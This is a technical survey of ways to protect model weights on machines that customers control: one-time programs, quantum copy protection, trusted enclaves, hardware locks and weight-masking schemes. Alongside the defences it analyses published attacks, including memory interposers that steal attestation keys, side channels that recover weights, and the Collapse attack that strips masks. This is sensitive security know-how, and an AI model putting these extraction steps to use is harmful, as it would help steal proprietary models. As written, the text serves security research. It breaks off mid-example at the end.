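Software alone cannot enforce a use count or an expiry date. A program's behaviour depends only on its stored state and its inputs, and the user can record and replay both. If a trial version stops after 100 uses and keeps its count on the disk, the user can reset the count by restoring an earlier state. The user can get around an expiry date by setting back the clock that the program reads.

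Asking a server for the time does not help either. Suppose the program sends the server a random number r and runs only if it gets back a signed message containing r and today's date. The random number is meant to stop the user from reusing an old reply. But the user can save the machine's entire state just before the program sends r, and keep the reply. If he restores that state a year later and delivers the same reply, the program accepts last year's date as current and runs on any input he chooses.

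The program could compute r from the input, so that each new input needs a new reply. But each reply would then be a token for one input, so the owner would again have to issue tokens.

Obfuscation doesn't help, because the user can copy and restore a program without understanding it. Ananth and La Placa (2020), in *Secure Software Leasing*, point out that someone who receives a perfectly obfuscated program can even obfuscate it again to produce a second working copy that looks different from the first.

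### One-time programs

*One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) showed that very simple hardware can limit how many times a program is used. A one-time program runs on one input of the user's choice and then becomes useless. It reveals nothing about the function beyond the output for that input. A k-time program does the same for k inputs.

The hardware is a one-time memory, which stores two keys, k₀ and k₁, and a marker that starts at 0. The user submits a bit b. If the marker is still 0, the device sets it to 1 and returns the key that matches b. After that it returns only an error. The device does no other computation and never accesses the key the user did not choose.

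To protect a model, the owner garbles it and stores the two labels for each input bit together in a separate memory. The user enters his input, gets one label from each memory and evaluates the garbled circuit on his own computer. Copying the circuit doesn't let him run it on a second input, because he has only one set of labels.

This simple version has a gap in its proof. Garbled circuits are usually proved secure by showing that anyone who knows an answer can fake a convincing circuit that produces it, so the real circuit reveals nothing more. But here the user sees the circuit before choosing his input, one memory at a time, so a faker would have to build the circuit before knowing the answer. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum fix this by adding a random bit to each memory, which the user receives whichever key he picks. He must combine the circuit's one-bit output with all these bits to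 read it. The faker can now wait until the user opens the last memory, then set its bit so that the output matches the answer. Longer outputs need a separate set of these random bits for each output bit.

The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, that nobody can reset the marker, and that keys the device has never read do not leak. The key it does read may leak, because the user gets it anyway. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum contrast this with an earlier design by Goldreich and Ostrovsky, in which a shielded processor decrypts and runs the whole program. That processor can also limit use if it has a counter, and the protected program stays small. But the processor uses its secret key at every step, and a single leak of that key breaks the protection.

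One-time programs need no clock or network, and the model's owner never sees the inputs. A k-time program also limits an extraction attack to k answers per package, although customers can pool their answers.

The obstacles are the size of the program and the amount of hardware it needs. One 28 by 28 image needs 6,272 one-time memories, and 1,000 images need about 6.3 million. Each image also needs its own garbled circuit, which takes 2.6 GB for the first layer alone. In 2008, making one-time programs much smaller with equally simple hardware would have required solving the major open problem of how two parties can compute together while exchanging less data than the computation has steps. Fully homomorphic encryption, which Gentry first constructed in 2009, solved that problem.

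Token-based obfuscation could make the one-time programs smaller. The owner could ship the reusable garbled model once and sell one-time programs that only turn an input into a token. Their size would not grow with the number of weights, and the owner would no longer see the inputs. However, the design would need just as many one-time memories, and making a token is itself a large computation to garble.

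One-time memories are also hard to obtain. In the blog post *One-Time Programs* (2022), the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that the hardware these programs require does not exist, although it would be much simpler than a typical smartcard. He and his collaborators looked for a way to build one-time programs from hardware already in phones and cloud services. According to *Information Theoretic One-Time Programs from Geometrically Local QNC_0 Adversaries* (2025), several groups have shown how to build one-time memories from reusable hardware tokens. That would make manufacture easier, but the model's owner would still have to trust a device that the user holds.

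### Quantum states that nobody can copy

Quantum physics appears to offer a way to prevent copying, because no procedure can duplicate an unknown quantum state. In 2009, Scott Aaronson proposed quantum copy protection, in which the owner delivers a program as a quantum state. The user can run it repeatedly but can't turn it into two states that both compute the function.

*New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) summarises an earlier result showing how to copy-protect any function that nobody can learn from its answers. The proof relies on an oracle, a black box that everyone can query and nobody can open. *Quantum Key Leasing for PKE and FHE with a Classical Lessor* (2023) lists a later construction that needs only an oracle for a non-quantum function. *More is Less* (2026) extends the protection to pirates who start with several copies and try to make one more. Its security proof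 also needs an oracle, and its version without one is heuristic. In practice, the owner would have to replace the oracle with an obfuscated program, so the limits on obfuscation would still apply.

Ananth and La Placa proved that some functions cannot be copy-protected even though nobody can learn them from their outputs alone. They constructed circuits for which anyone with a working quantum version can efficiently recover an ordinary circuit, which can be copied like any other file. The proof adapts techniques from the impossibility proof for obfuscation, and assumes that quantum computers can't solve Learning with Errors and that homomorphic encryption exists for quantum computations. Like the unobfuscatable programs, these circuits are contrived. Copy protection also cannot work for functions that a user can learn, because he can write a fresh program for them.

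Ananth and La Placa also propose a weaker goal, secure software leasing. In one version, the user returns the quantum state when the lease ends, and the owner checks it. The user must then be unable to keep another copy that works with the official procedure for running the program. This could help a company whose software runs only on its own game console. It is a poor fit for a model on a machine the user controls, because the user can write a different procedure. *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* criticises the definition for explicitly allowing the user to copy the program's function. Ananth and La Placa's construction covers only a subclass of compute-and-compare programs, which return nothing on almost every input. Researchers have since achieved full copy protection without oracles for signing, decryption and pseudorandom functions. None of these results covers an ordinary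 classifier or language model.

Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila proved in 2013 that quantum one-time programs are impossible for functions that always give the same answer to the same input. If a classifier is certain to label an image "cat", reading the label doesn't disturb the quantum state. The user can then run the calculation backwards to restore the original state and start again with another image.

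One-time programs might work better for a language model that chooses its words at random, because reading one of many possible replies can permanently disturb the quantum state. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024) constructs one-time programs for all randomised functions using an oracle, under a definition that accounts for users who undo their own evaluations. It also shows, under assumptions like those of Ananth and La Placa, that some highly random functions have no secure one-time program without the oracle.

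Randomness also protects only the part of a reply that varies. Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs*, explain that if every possible reply to an input shares some feature, the user can extract that feature for many inputs. For example, a medical model's reports might vary in wording but always name the same disease for a given patient, so the user could learn the diagnoses of many patients from a program meant to run once. Gupte and colleagues also prove that no general compiler can produce one-time programs that always leak as little as possible, unless quantum computers can efficiently solve a class of problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

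## Trusted hardware inside the user's machine

The signature lock failed because the user could delete its test and keep the model. An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of the processor that isolates a program so that even the machine's administrator cannot read its memory. The user can still edit the owner's program to remove such a test, but the processor then reports that the code has changed, and the owner withholds the key to the weights.

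*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) describes the main types of trusted hardware. Intel's SGX isolates a single application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so developers can protect existing software without rewriting it. Arm's TrustZone does a similar job on phones, where it already protects films and music from copying. Intel has dropped SGX from its processors for personal computers but still builds it into server chips, so a customer with an ordinary new laptop can't use it.

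Companies mostly use enclaves to protect themselves from a cloud provider. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that an enclave can stop the provider from seeing what its customer computes. A model owner needs the same protection from the user, who has the machine on their own premises.

### From an encrypted file to an answer

A typical deployment on an Intel server works like this:

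1. The owner encrypts the weights with a random key K and sends them to the user, along with the program that runs the model. The program contains no secrets.
2. The user starts the program in an enclave. As the code loads, the processor computes a digest of it, called the measurement. The operating system cannot change this value.
3. The program generates a key pair inside the enclave. It asks the processor for a report that contains the measurement, the new public key and a random number from the owner.
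4. A small enclave supplied by Intel signs the report with an attestation key. A second Intel enclave vouches for that key with the machine's provisioning certification key, and a certificate from Intel vouches for the machine.
5. The owner checks the signatures, the machine's security updates and the random number, which shows that the report is new. It also checks that the measurement matches the program it published.
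6. The owner encrypts K with the public key from the report and sends it back. Only the enclave has the matching private key.
7. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model. The user's input goes in and the answer comes out.

If the program includes the signature lock's test, the user now needs a valid token for every new input. The owner never sees the input, and inference needs no homomorphic encryption.

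SGX also lets an enclave seal data, meaning encrypt it for storage so that the enclave can recover it later. The model's owner can use sealing to let the user work offline after the first key release. But the user can restore an earlier copy of a sealed use count, so limiting the number of uses requires either a hardware counter that nobody can turn back or regular contact with the owner's server.

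The enclave also does nothing to stop a user from training a surrogate on the answers.

### Whom the owner has to trust

The owner's guarantee depends on several parties:

- The processor's manufacturer has to design the isolation correctly and keep its signing keys safe. If the model runs on a graphics chip, the owner also has to trust that chip's manufacturer.
- The authors of all the software inside the enclave have to avoid mistakes that leak the weights. This includes the AI library and the mathematical functions it calls. With TDX or SEV, it includes an operating system too.
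- Whoever runs the owner's key server has to release K only after a proper check.
- Whoever has physical possession of the machine must not tamper with it. In a cloud data centre this is the provider. For a model on the customer's premises, it is the customer.

The user also has to trust the program, because the enclave hides what the program does with his data. If the owner publishes the source code, the user can inspect it, compile it and compare its measurement with the one the enclave reports. The owner can usually publish the code, because only the weights need to stay secret.

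### Programs that need a particular device

There is also a theoretical reason to expect more protection from hardware than from software. Alpirez Bock and colleagues constructed an encryption scheme that is secure against attackers who have only black-box access, but that no software compiler can protect. The scheme runs each message as a program on several test messages. If the results match its own encryptions, it attaches its secret key to the output.

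Nobody without the key can write a program that passes this test. But a user who has the encryption program can submit that program's code as the message and receive the key. Obfuscating the code does not prevent this, as with the unobfuscatable programs of Barak and colleagues, so even iO cannot protect every secure cipher.

The attack fails if the program needs a value from a separate device for each encryption, because the program's text alone then can't encrypt and so does not pass the test. An earlier paper by Alpirez Bock, Fischlin and others gives a method for protecting any secure symmetric encryption scheme (one that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt) in this setting, and proves that it works if iO exists and the device can compute a suitable pseudorandom function.

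The proof uses the same kind of guard as the backdoor in an obfuscated model. The program derives a fresh key for each message and encrypts only if a pseudorandom generator turns the device's value into a stored string. By the same argument as for the backdoor, an attacker who lacks that value cannot tell whether the program contains the guarded code.

This result is of limited use to a model owner because it covers encryption, not neural networks, and needs iO, which nobody can run at a useful size. It also assumes that the attacker, such as malware on someone else's phone, can collect only a limited number of values from the device. A paying customer has the device and can request as many values from it as he likes. Binding a program to hardware can prevent him from giving away a working copy, but he can still use his own copy freely.

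Alpirez Bock and colleagues also caution that their negative and positive results are not exact opposites, so together they do not prove that hardware generally makes protection easier. The results do show that one obstacle disappears when the software is incomplete without the device.

### A small chip that handles every secret

A general-purpose enclave is complicated, and complicated hardware tends to have flaws. *OBSCURE*, by Mercadier, Nguyen and colleagues, uses a much simpler chip that executes a few instructions at a time and stores nothing between requests except its keys. It builds on a theoretical design that Goyal and colleagues published in 2010.

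The owner splits the program into short groups of instructions and encrypts each group, including any weights it contains. The user's computer stores everything and sends the chip one encrypted group at a time, with its encrypted inputs. The chip decrypts them, does the arithmetic and returns encrypted results. Apart from its encryption circuits, the chip needs only a few dozen registers, which hold less than 1.3 KB. HOP, an earlier secure processor, needed more than 512 KB of protected memory.

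A user might try to swap two groups of instructions, feed a hidden value into the step that reveals the answer, or mix values from different runs. The chip can detect all three because each encrypted value carries an authenticated label identifying the step that produced it and the run it belongs to. This prevents the kind of abuse that makes a decryption service for encrypted weights dangerous.

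If the chip is tamper-resistant and its encryption is secure, the result is virtual black-box obfuscation, which is impossible in software for programs in general. The guarantee holds even if the attacker's output isn't limited to a single bit, because a printout of the whole obfuscated program does nothing without the chip. The owner can include a token check that the user can't remove, but the chip can't count uses, so old tokens keep working. A user could also let other people send requests to his chip over the internet.

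Speed is the main obstacle. Mercadier and colleagues tested a digit-recognition network with eight hidden layers of 100 units, or roughly 100,000 weights. They protected the weights but left the structure visible. The smallest version of the chip would need about 22,000 requests per image, which would take 36.7 seconds at an estimated 600 requests per second on a common 120 MHz microcontroller. Larger versions need fewer requests but take longer on each, so the total time stays the same.

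At the same rate per weight, a language model with 7 billion parameters would take about 30 days to generate each token. Generating several tokens a second would require a chip millions of times faster. The design makes more sense for a small model or for one valuable component of a larger program.

### Models made to run badly on other hardware

In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) try to tie a model to a type of chip without using an enclave. They assume the attacker has the stored model but not the authorised hardware.

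A soft lock makes the model slow or inaccurate on chips other than the authorised ones. For example, some chips save time by skipping weights that are zero, and the owner can train a model to work well with one proportion of zeros and badly with another. On a standard image test with ten categories, one locked network was 93% accurate in the authorised setting and 10% accurate in the wrong one, which is no better than guessing.

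However, software on other hardware can imitate the authorised setting. Clifford and colleagues found that this imitation made a language model with 2.7 billion parameters run about half as fast. Retraining can also break the lock. For one version, about five passes over the training data restored most of the accuracy, although versions with fewer zeros resisted retraining better. In some cases, adding random noise to the weights was enough.

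A hard lock encrypts the weights with a key derived from a property of the chip, such as the number of clock cycles it takes for a fixed calculation. This number has at most 20 bits, so an attacker has only about a million values to try. It also identifies a family of chips rather than a single chip. For instance, NVIDIA's RTX 3090 and RTX A6000 gave the same value. A better source is the pattern of zeros and ones in a chip's memory when it is switched on, which can be unique to that chip and too long to guess.

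Clifford and colleagues state that none of these locks provides security by itself, and they do not consider attackers who have the authorised hardware. That excludes paying customers, who can copy the weights from memory because their machines unlock them during loading. The locks are therefore better suited to protecting a model from theft in transit.

### Graphics chips, phones and customers' data centres

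Large models need graphics chips, some of which support confidential computing. According to a timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk, NVIDIA's H100, which has this feature, shipped in 2023, and in May 2025 Google announced computing clusters that use the feature. Cheng and colleagues were therefore wrong to describe enclaves on graphics chips as unavailable when they proposed OML in 2024. Blackwell, the successor to the H100's Hopper generation, also supports confidential computing. But of the ten AI accelerators that Clifford and colleagues compared, only the H100 and H200 had a TEE.

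*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that the system encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the graphics chip, and between graphics chips in the same protected group. This matters because an earlier attack, Hermes, reconstructed a neural network exactly by recording unencrypted traffic on the connection to the graphics chip.

The weights in the graphics chip's own memory are not encrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. The chip controls which software may read them, but Jain and colleagues warn that someone who probes the hardware or gets around its firmware could still recover them. Their tool, CloakLM, scatters the weights around the memory to make a captured copy harder to interpret. It relies on a trustworthy operating system, so it would not stop a user who controls the machine.

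They put the extra delay from confidential computing at about 10% to 20%, citing earlier work. Even a delay several times longer would be tiny compared with the slowdown from homomorphic encryption. The weights cross the connection once, when the model starts, and then stay on the graphics chip, so encrypting them in transit does not delay later answers.

Huang and colleagues distinguish between phone systems that run the whole model in an isolated environment and those that protect only selected layers or weights. Running the whole model in isolation is difficult because the isolated environment normally has little memory and no access to the phone's AI accelerator. TZ-LLM, which runs language models in TrustZone, addresses both problems by loading and decrypting weights shortly before they are used and by letting the isolated environment share the accelerator with ordinary apps. The alternative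 is to mask the weights and let an ordinary, untrusted chip do most of the arithmetic.

Companies now also sell access to leading models on the customer's own premises. In 2025, Google announced that customers could run its Gemini models in their own data centres on Blackwell hardware with confidential computing. Customers can keep their data on site, and the enclave is meant to prevent them from obtaining Google's weights.

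### Recovering weights by watching the enclave

The user's operating system still controls when an enclave runs and which memory it uses. It can interrupt the enclave after every instruction and see which blocks of memory the enclave has touched, though not what they contain. Intel does not promise to hide this pattern and leaves it to developers to write code whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets.

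Spielman and colleagues showed that common AI software does not meet this requirement. Their attacker has full administrator rights and knows the program's code, but has no physical access to the machine and doesn't need to see the model's answers. The attack exploits the exponential function, which many networks use in their units. A typical implementation takes shortcuts for very large or very small values, so the number of instructions it runs reveals roughly what value it received. By choosing the model's inputs, the attacker can use this information to form equations for the weights.

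They tested this on a small network that predicts insurance costs, running inside an SGX enclave. Its first layer has 11 inputs and 100 units, with 1,200 weights and constants. The attack recovered all of them with an average error below 1%, using about 20 runs of the model for each, or 24,000 in total. Carlini and colleagues needed a similar number for their exact copy, 30 queries per parameter, but their attack required precise numerical outputs from the model.

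The deeper layers were much harder to recover. In a second network, the attack fully recovered the first layer but obtained only partial information about the next one, because an attacker can't freely choose that layer's inputs. These results show that an enclave can leak secret weights even when the hardware works as its manufacturer intended, but they don't show that a user can extract a whole language model this way.

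Software changes can close this leak. Spielman and colleagues found no such leak in the four functions they tested in TensorFlow's standard processor version, but PyTorch's version of one common function was vulnerable. They point out that this safety was usually a side effect of making the code faster, so a different compiler setting could remove it. Limiting the number of runs or the range of inputs would also slow the attack. If every run needs a token, 24,000 runs require 24,000 tokens, unless the user can get useful results by reusing old tokens.

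Other attacks watch the encrypted memory itself. Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, which extracted model weights in 2024 from the way encrypted data changed.

### Reading the memory modules

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's memory module and its slot. Everything the processor writes to that module passes through the board in encrypted form.

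These attacks exploit deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can build a dictionary of which ciphertexts stand for which values and use it to read secrets. Early versions of SGX on personal computers avoided this weakness, but they could protect much less memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel gave up the stronger encryption to raise the limit from 512 MB to 1 TB. Server enclaves also lost their protection against replay, in which an attacker restores old memory contents.

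WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads the memory traffic. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers built the interposer from second-hand electronics. Battering RAM redirects memory accesses, which according to Intel lets the attacker read and write SGX-protected memory at will. KU Leuven, which developed Battering RAM with researchers in Birmingham, says that Intel and AMD had issued software fixes for an earlier attack but that the underlying hardware was still vulnerable. TEE.fail extends the WireTap approach to newer servers with DDR5 memory.

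| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and write access to SGX memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel provisioning keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, as Schneier notes, but the machine's owner already has that.

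Attestation keys are the most valuable target for someone who wants a model. According to WireTap, as reported by The Hacker News (2025), a stolen key lets an attacker pose as genuine SGX hardware while running the code in the open. In the deployment above, the attacker would send the owner a forged report in step 4. Every check in step 5 would succeed, and the owner would send K to an ordinary program that saves the decrypted weights to a file. With one short attestation key, the attacker wouldn't have to read billions of weights through the interposer.

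Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from an Intel machine that had all its security updates, and used it to sign false reports for both SGX and TDX. They could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran two applications, including an interface for a language model, without any TEE protection while passing NVIDIA's confidential computing check. A secure graphics chip therefore doesn't help the model's owner if the owner's software can't tell whether the chip is in the customer's machine.

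Protecting the attestation keys better would solve only part of the problem. In another test, Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key directly from an application's enclave, without attacking the attestation system. On AMD's newest servers, ciphertext hiding stops other software from reading the encrypted contents of memory, but it doesn't hide memory traffic from a board plugged into the memory slot.

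A graphics chip's memory is harder to tap because manufacturers usually build it into the same package as the processor, leaving no slot for an interposer. This protection helps only if the owner's key reaches a genuine enclave.

### When the attacker owns the server

Intel and AMD regard these attacks as out of scope, meaning their TEEs were never supposed to prevent them. Intel said in its 2025 security announcement, *TEE.fail*, that the new attack does not change this position. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a software update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory, so they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

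The exclusion is reasonable for a cloud data centre. The provider locks the building, watches the staff and would lose a lot of business if customers learned that it had tampered with their servers, so an enclave there mainly has to stop software attacks.

When a model runs on the user's own machine, a guarantee that excludes physical attacks doesn't cover the most important attacker, the user. The user can open the case, plug in an interposer and work for months without having to avoid detection. The equipment costs a tiny fraction of the cost of training a large model. The attack also takes expertise, but one skilled person could extract a key, decrypt the weights and sell them to others.

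A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key once it learns of the theft, and the model's owner can refuse to accept the same machine's key from several places. Neither measure recovers weights that the thief has already decrypted. Encrypting the file differently for each customer does not help either, because every file decrypts to the same model.

After Chuang and colleagues disclosed their attack, several blockchain projects began to check processors' locations or to accept only listed processors in secure buildings. A model owner can do the same and release K only to machines in data centres it trusts. This protects a customer's rented server but excludes machines the customer keeps at home or in its own office.

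An owner who wants to serve those customers could list a server's processor in advance, deliver the server sealed and inspect it regularly. A bank or hospital might agree to this, and a contract would give it a reason not to open the case. Inspections are impractical for millions of consumers, and the owner has to assume that at least one of them will try to open the case.

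## Splitting a model between an enclave and an untrusted accelerator

An ordinary phone or laptop may have an enclave in its main processor, but its graphics chip rarely has one. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) puts the enclave memory on such devices at 16 to 64 MB for TrustZone and about 128 MB for SGX. That is too little for even a single weight matrix of the language model LLaMA-3-8B, which takes up 224 MB as 32-bit integers. Enclaves are also slow, and *LoRO*, a 2025 proposal for protecting language models, gives a 112-fold slowdown for running one entirely inside an enclave.

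Designers therefore split the work. According to Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, multiplying by weight matrices accounts for about two thirds of a language model's arithmetic, and multiplying intermediate results with one another for about a quarter. The other functions need less than 8%. The enclave keeps those functions and leaves the multiplications to an ordinary graphics chip, where the user can see everything. A layer with weight matrix W then works as follows:

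1. The enclave masks W and stores the masked matrix in ordinary memory.
2. When the layer's input X arrives, the enclave sends it to the graphics chip.
3. The chip multiplies X by the masked matrix and returns the product.
4. The enclave removes the effect of the mask, which leaves XW, and applies the layer's remaining functions.

These designs take the enclave's own security for granted, although a user who opens the case may be able to break it.

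### Why a perfect mask saves no work

The safest mask is a matrix R of random numbers, which the enclave adds to W. If the enclave calculates with integers modulo a large prime and picks every entry of R uniformly, W + R is equally likely to be any matrix, so the user learns nothing about W from it.

The enclave recovers the answer by subtraction:

XW = X(W + R) − XR

But R is as large as W and has no pattern to exploit, so computing XR takes as many multiplications as computing XW. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is 16.8 million multiplications per token, so the enclave might as well compute XW itself. It can't compute XR in advance, because X depends on what the user asks.

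*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls such a mask self-defeating. Practical schemes use masks with some structure that lets them be removed with little computation.

### Four cheap masks

Take a layer with three inputs and three outputs:

```
     2 1 0
W =  1 3 1      x = (1, 2, 1)      xW = (4, 8, 6)
     0 1 4
```

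- A sparse mask changes only a few weights. Suppose the enclave adds 5 to the last weight in the second row. The chip returns (4, 8, 16). The enclave multiplies the second input by 5 and subtracts the result, 10, from the last number.
- A low-rank mask adds multiples of a few secret columns to all the columns of W. With the single secret column (1, 2, 1), the enclave might add it three times to the first column of W, once to the second and twice to the third. The chip returns (22, 14, 18). The enclave multiplies x by the secret column, which gives 6, and subtracts 18, 6 and 12. The number of independent secret columns is the mask's rank, here 1.
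- A column permutation changes the order of the columns. With the order 3, 1, 2, the chip returns (6, 4, 8), and the enclave puts the numbers back in order.
- A column scaling multiplies each column by a secret number. With 2, 5 and 3, the chip returns (8, 40, 18), and the enclave divides.

In each case the enclave ends up with (4, 8, 6). With a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, for each text token the enclave needs 8,192 multiplications to remove a rank-1 mask, 4,096 divisions to undo scaling, and no arithmetic to undo a permutation.

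Most published schemes use only one of these masks. NNSplitter changes about 0.002% of the weights, LoRO adds a low-rank mask, TransLinkGuard permutes the weights, and Soter and TSQP scale them.

### Why combining the masks gives nothing new

A designer might hope that a long chain of cheap masks would be much harder to undo than a single one. Zhou and colleagues prove that every efficient combination of the four has the form

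(W + S + L)DΠ

where S is a sparse mask, L a low-rank mask, D a scaling and Π a permutation. The proof rewrites any chain in four steps:

1. Multiply out the brackets. Scaling or permuting W + L gives a scaled or permuted W plus a scaled or permuted L, which is still low-rank. A sparse mask stays sparse in the same way. After this step, all the scalings and permutations act directly on W, and the added masks stand separately.
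2. Put the scalings before the permutations. Moving the columns into the order 3, 1, 2 and then scaling by 2, 5 and 3 has the same effect as scaling the original columns by 5, 3 and 2 and then moving them.
3. Merge masks of the same type. Two scalings make one scaling, and two permutations make one permutation. The sum of two low-rank masks has at most their combined rank, and the sum of two sparse masks has at most their combined number of nonzero entries.
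4. The chain is now WDΠ + L + S. Undo D and Π on the two added masks and move them inside the bracket. They remain low-rank and sparse.

An attack on this one form therefore works against every combination of the four masks that takes little computation. The theorem doesn't cover combinations that take too much computation for the enclave, such as one that adds so many low-rank masks that their total rank is no longer low.

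### Matching columns with a public model

Scaling and permutation preserve each column's direction, meaning the ratios between its entries. In the example, scaling turns the column (1, 3, 1) into (5, 15, 5). Someone who sees only the masked matrix can't tell a column's original length or position. But most owners fine-tune a public base model instead of training from scratch, and fine-tuning changes the columns' directions only slightly.

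Suppose the matching column of the public model is (1.1, 2.9, 1.0). Cosine similarity measures how close two vectors are in direction, with 1 for identical directions. The public column's similarity to (5, 15, 5) is 0.999, but its similarity to the other two scaled columns is only 0.70 and 0.51. The attacker now knows where the masked column belongs. Dividing the masked column's length by the public column's gives an estimated scaling factor of 5.09, close to the true value of 5.

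ArrowMatch, the attack in *Game of Arrows*, uses this idea. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker follows the protocol, can identify the public base model, and has labelled data amounting to less than 1% of the training set. The attacker matches every column, adjusts its length, and then trains the resulting model on this data to correct the remaining errors.

The tests of ArrowMatch covered four models, seven datasets and five masking schemes. Its surrogates reached 1.67 times the accuracy of surrogates trained without the masked weights, compared with 1.70 times when the weights were unprotected.

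Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak as a remedy. It adds a different multiple of one secret vector to every column before permuting them, so the columns no longer point in their original directions. Under the ArrowMatch attack, ArrowCloak leaked only about 10% more than running the entire model in the enclave would, and inference was 2.83 times faster. They also linked ArrowCloak's security to Learning with Errors. But the added multiples form a low-rank mask of rank 1, so ArrowCloak is another case of (W + S + L)DΠ.

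### How Collapse removes the low-rank mask

A low-rank mask can change a column only along a few directions. The secret column (1, 2, 1) in the example has equal first and third entries, so the mask always adds the same amount to both, and subtracting the third entry from the first cancels that amount. The first column of W is (2, 1, 0) and its masked version is (5, 7, 3). In both, the first entry minus the third is 2. In a model with 768 entries per column, a rank-2 mask leaves 766 independent linear combinations of a column's entries unchanged.

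To find them, the attacker has to know the directions of the mask. Collapse, the attack by Zhou and colleagues, gets these by comparing several masked versions of the same matrix. The enclave supplies them itself, because many schemes regularly choose new masks to stop attackers from collecting data about the old ones. The attack has three stages:

1. Align the columns of different versions. The attacker takes 32 columns from each of two versions and counts how many of the 64 are linearly independent. With rank-2 masks, the count is 36 if both sets come from the same original columns, and it rises by one for each column that doesn't match. He swaps columns until the count falls to 36, then finds the individual pairs by removing and adding columns.
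2. Remove the low-rank masks. The attacker takes two groups of different columns from a pair of aligned versions. The original weights in the two groups have no directions in common, so the only directions both groups share come from the masks. He repeats this with a second pair and solves a system of linear equations to subtract the masks.
3. Compare the result with the public base model. This gives the original column order and approximate scaling factors. Entries that differ unusually from the base model probably belong to the sparse mask, so he replaces them with the base model's values. He then trains the model on a small set of labelled examples.

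Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on four models with 86 million to 1.54 billion parameters. The tasks were image classification and three kinds of text classification, and the attacker had at most 1% of the training data. The table gives averages over ten combinations of model and task.

| Scheme | Masks | Surrogate trained directly from masked weights | Surrogate from Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
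| NNSplitter | Sparse | 39.6% | 90.5% |
| LoRO | Low-rank | 41.1% | 90.6% |
| TSQP | Scaling | 40.5% | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | Permutation | 41.0% | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | Low-rank, scaling, permutation | 41.0% | 90.3% |
| General form | All four | 39.7% | 90.0% |

Surrogates built from unprotected weights had an average accuracy of 91.1%. An attacker who had only the public model and the 1% of data reached 62.5%. In all 60 tests, the Collapse surrogate was at most three percentage points less accurate than the one built from unprotected weights.

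The masks stop an attacker who simply uses the masked weights as a starting point, which probably explains why they looked secure in earlier tests. But the 62.5% may exaggerate how much the leak contributes. For BERT on a sentiment task with two possible answers, the attacker without the leak reached only 58%, barely better than guessing, and more careful training might have raised that. The masks still fail to protect the model, because the Collapse surrogates are almost as good as the unprotected model regardless of the baseline.

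The accuracy results come from one run per setting, and the tasks don't include text generation. In a separate test on BERT, three runs recovered the column order perfectly and the low-rank mask with 99.97% similarity. Collapse needs a known base model and at least four masked versions. The experiments kept the sparse mask fixed while the other masks changed. Zhou and colleagues describe an extension for changing sparse masks but don't report measurements of it.

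Choosing new masks more often therefore gives the attacker more to compare. Keeping one mask forever would stop this version of the attack, but a single low-rank mask strong enough to hide the columns would probably stand out as the component they all share.

### Mixing columns and rows

Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger scheme. It combines columns in pairs and rows in pairs, so that no masked column or row is a copy of a single original. Each column mixes with only one other, so the enclave can still undo the mixing with little computation.

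Collapse then produced surrogates with an average accuracy of 62.2%, about the same as without the masked weights. However, Zhou and colleagues did not adapt Collapse to the new scheme, and they explicitly make no general security claim. Collapse relies on matching single columns, so it was likely to fail here. ArrowCloak similarly withstood ArrowMatch but was later defeated by Collapse. An adapted attack could search for pairs of columns in the public model. A matrix with 768 columns has only 294,528 pairs, although the mixed rows would make the search harder.

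The stronger scheme takes about as long to run as the older ones. One block of BERT took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak. In both cases, the graphics chip accounted for less than 1% of the time, and nearly all the rest went into moving data in and out of the enclave and removing masks. The prototype runs Python in the enclave, and a better implementation could reduce the delay, but the enclave would still have a lot of work to do, even with masks that need little computation.

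### Masks prepared in advance

A user who knows a layer's true inputs and outputs can solve for its weights, so some schemes mask the inputs too. TransLinkGuard adds a random vector m to the input of one large matrix in each layer and shuffles the result. To remove the effect of m, the enclave has to compute m times the weight matrix, which takes as much computation as the original multiplication.

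Saini and colleagues timed this method with LLaMA-3-8B on a server with an SGX enclave. With a fresh random vector every time, the model took 187 seconds to produce its first token after a 128-token prompt. A shortcut reduced this to 3.61 seconds. At startup, the enclave chooses a few random vectors, for example ten, and stores each one with its product. It then makes every new mask by adding together random multiples of these vectors, and gets the mask's effect by adding the same multiples of the stored products. The stored data takes about 0.7 MB per layer.

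The masks look different each time, but they are all combinations of the same ten vectors. Suppose the enclave stores just one vector, (2, 1, 3), and its secret shuffle swaps the first two positions:

- The attacker submits (0, 0, 0). The enclave adds twice its stored vector, (4, 2, 6), and shuffles the sum, so he gets back (2, 4, 6). He now knows that every shuffled mask is a multiple of (1, 2, 3).
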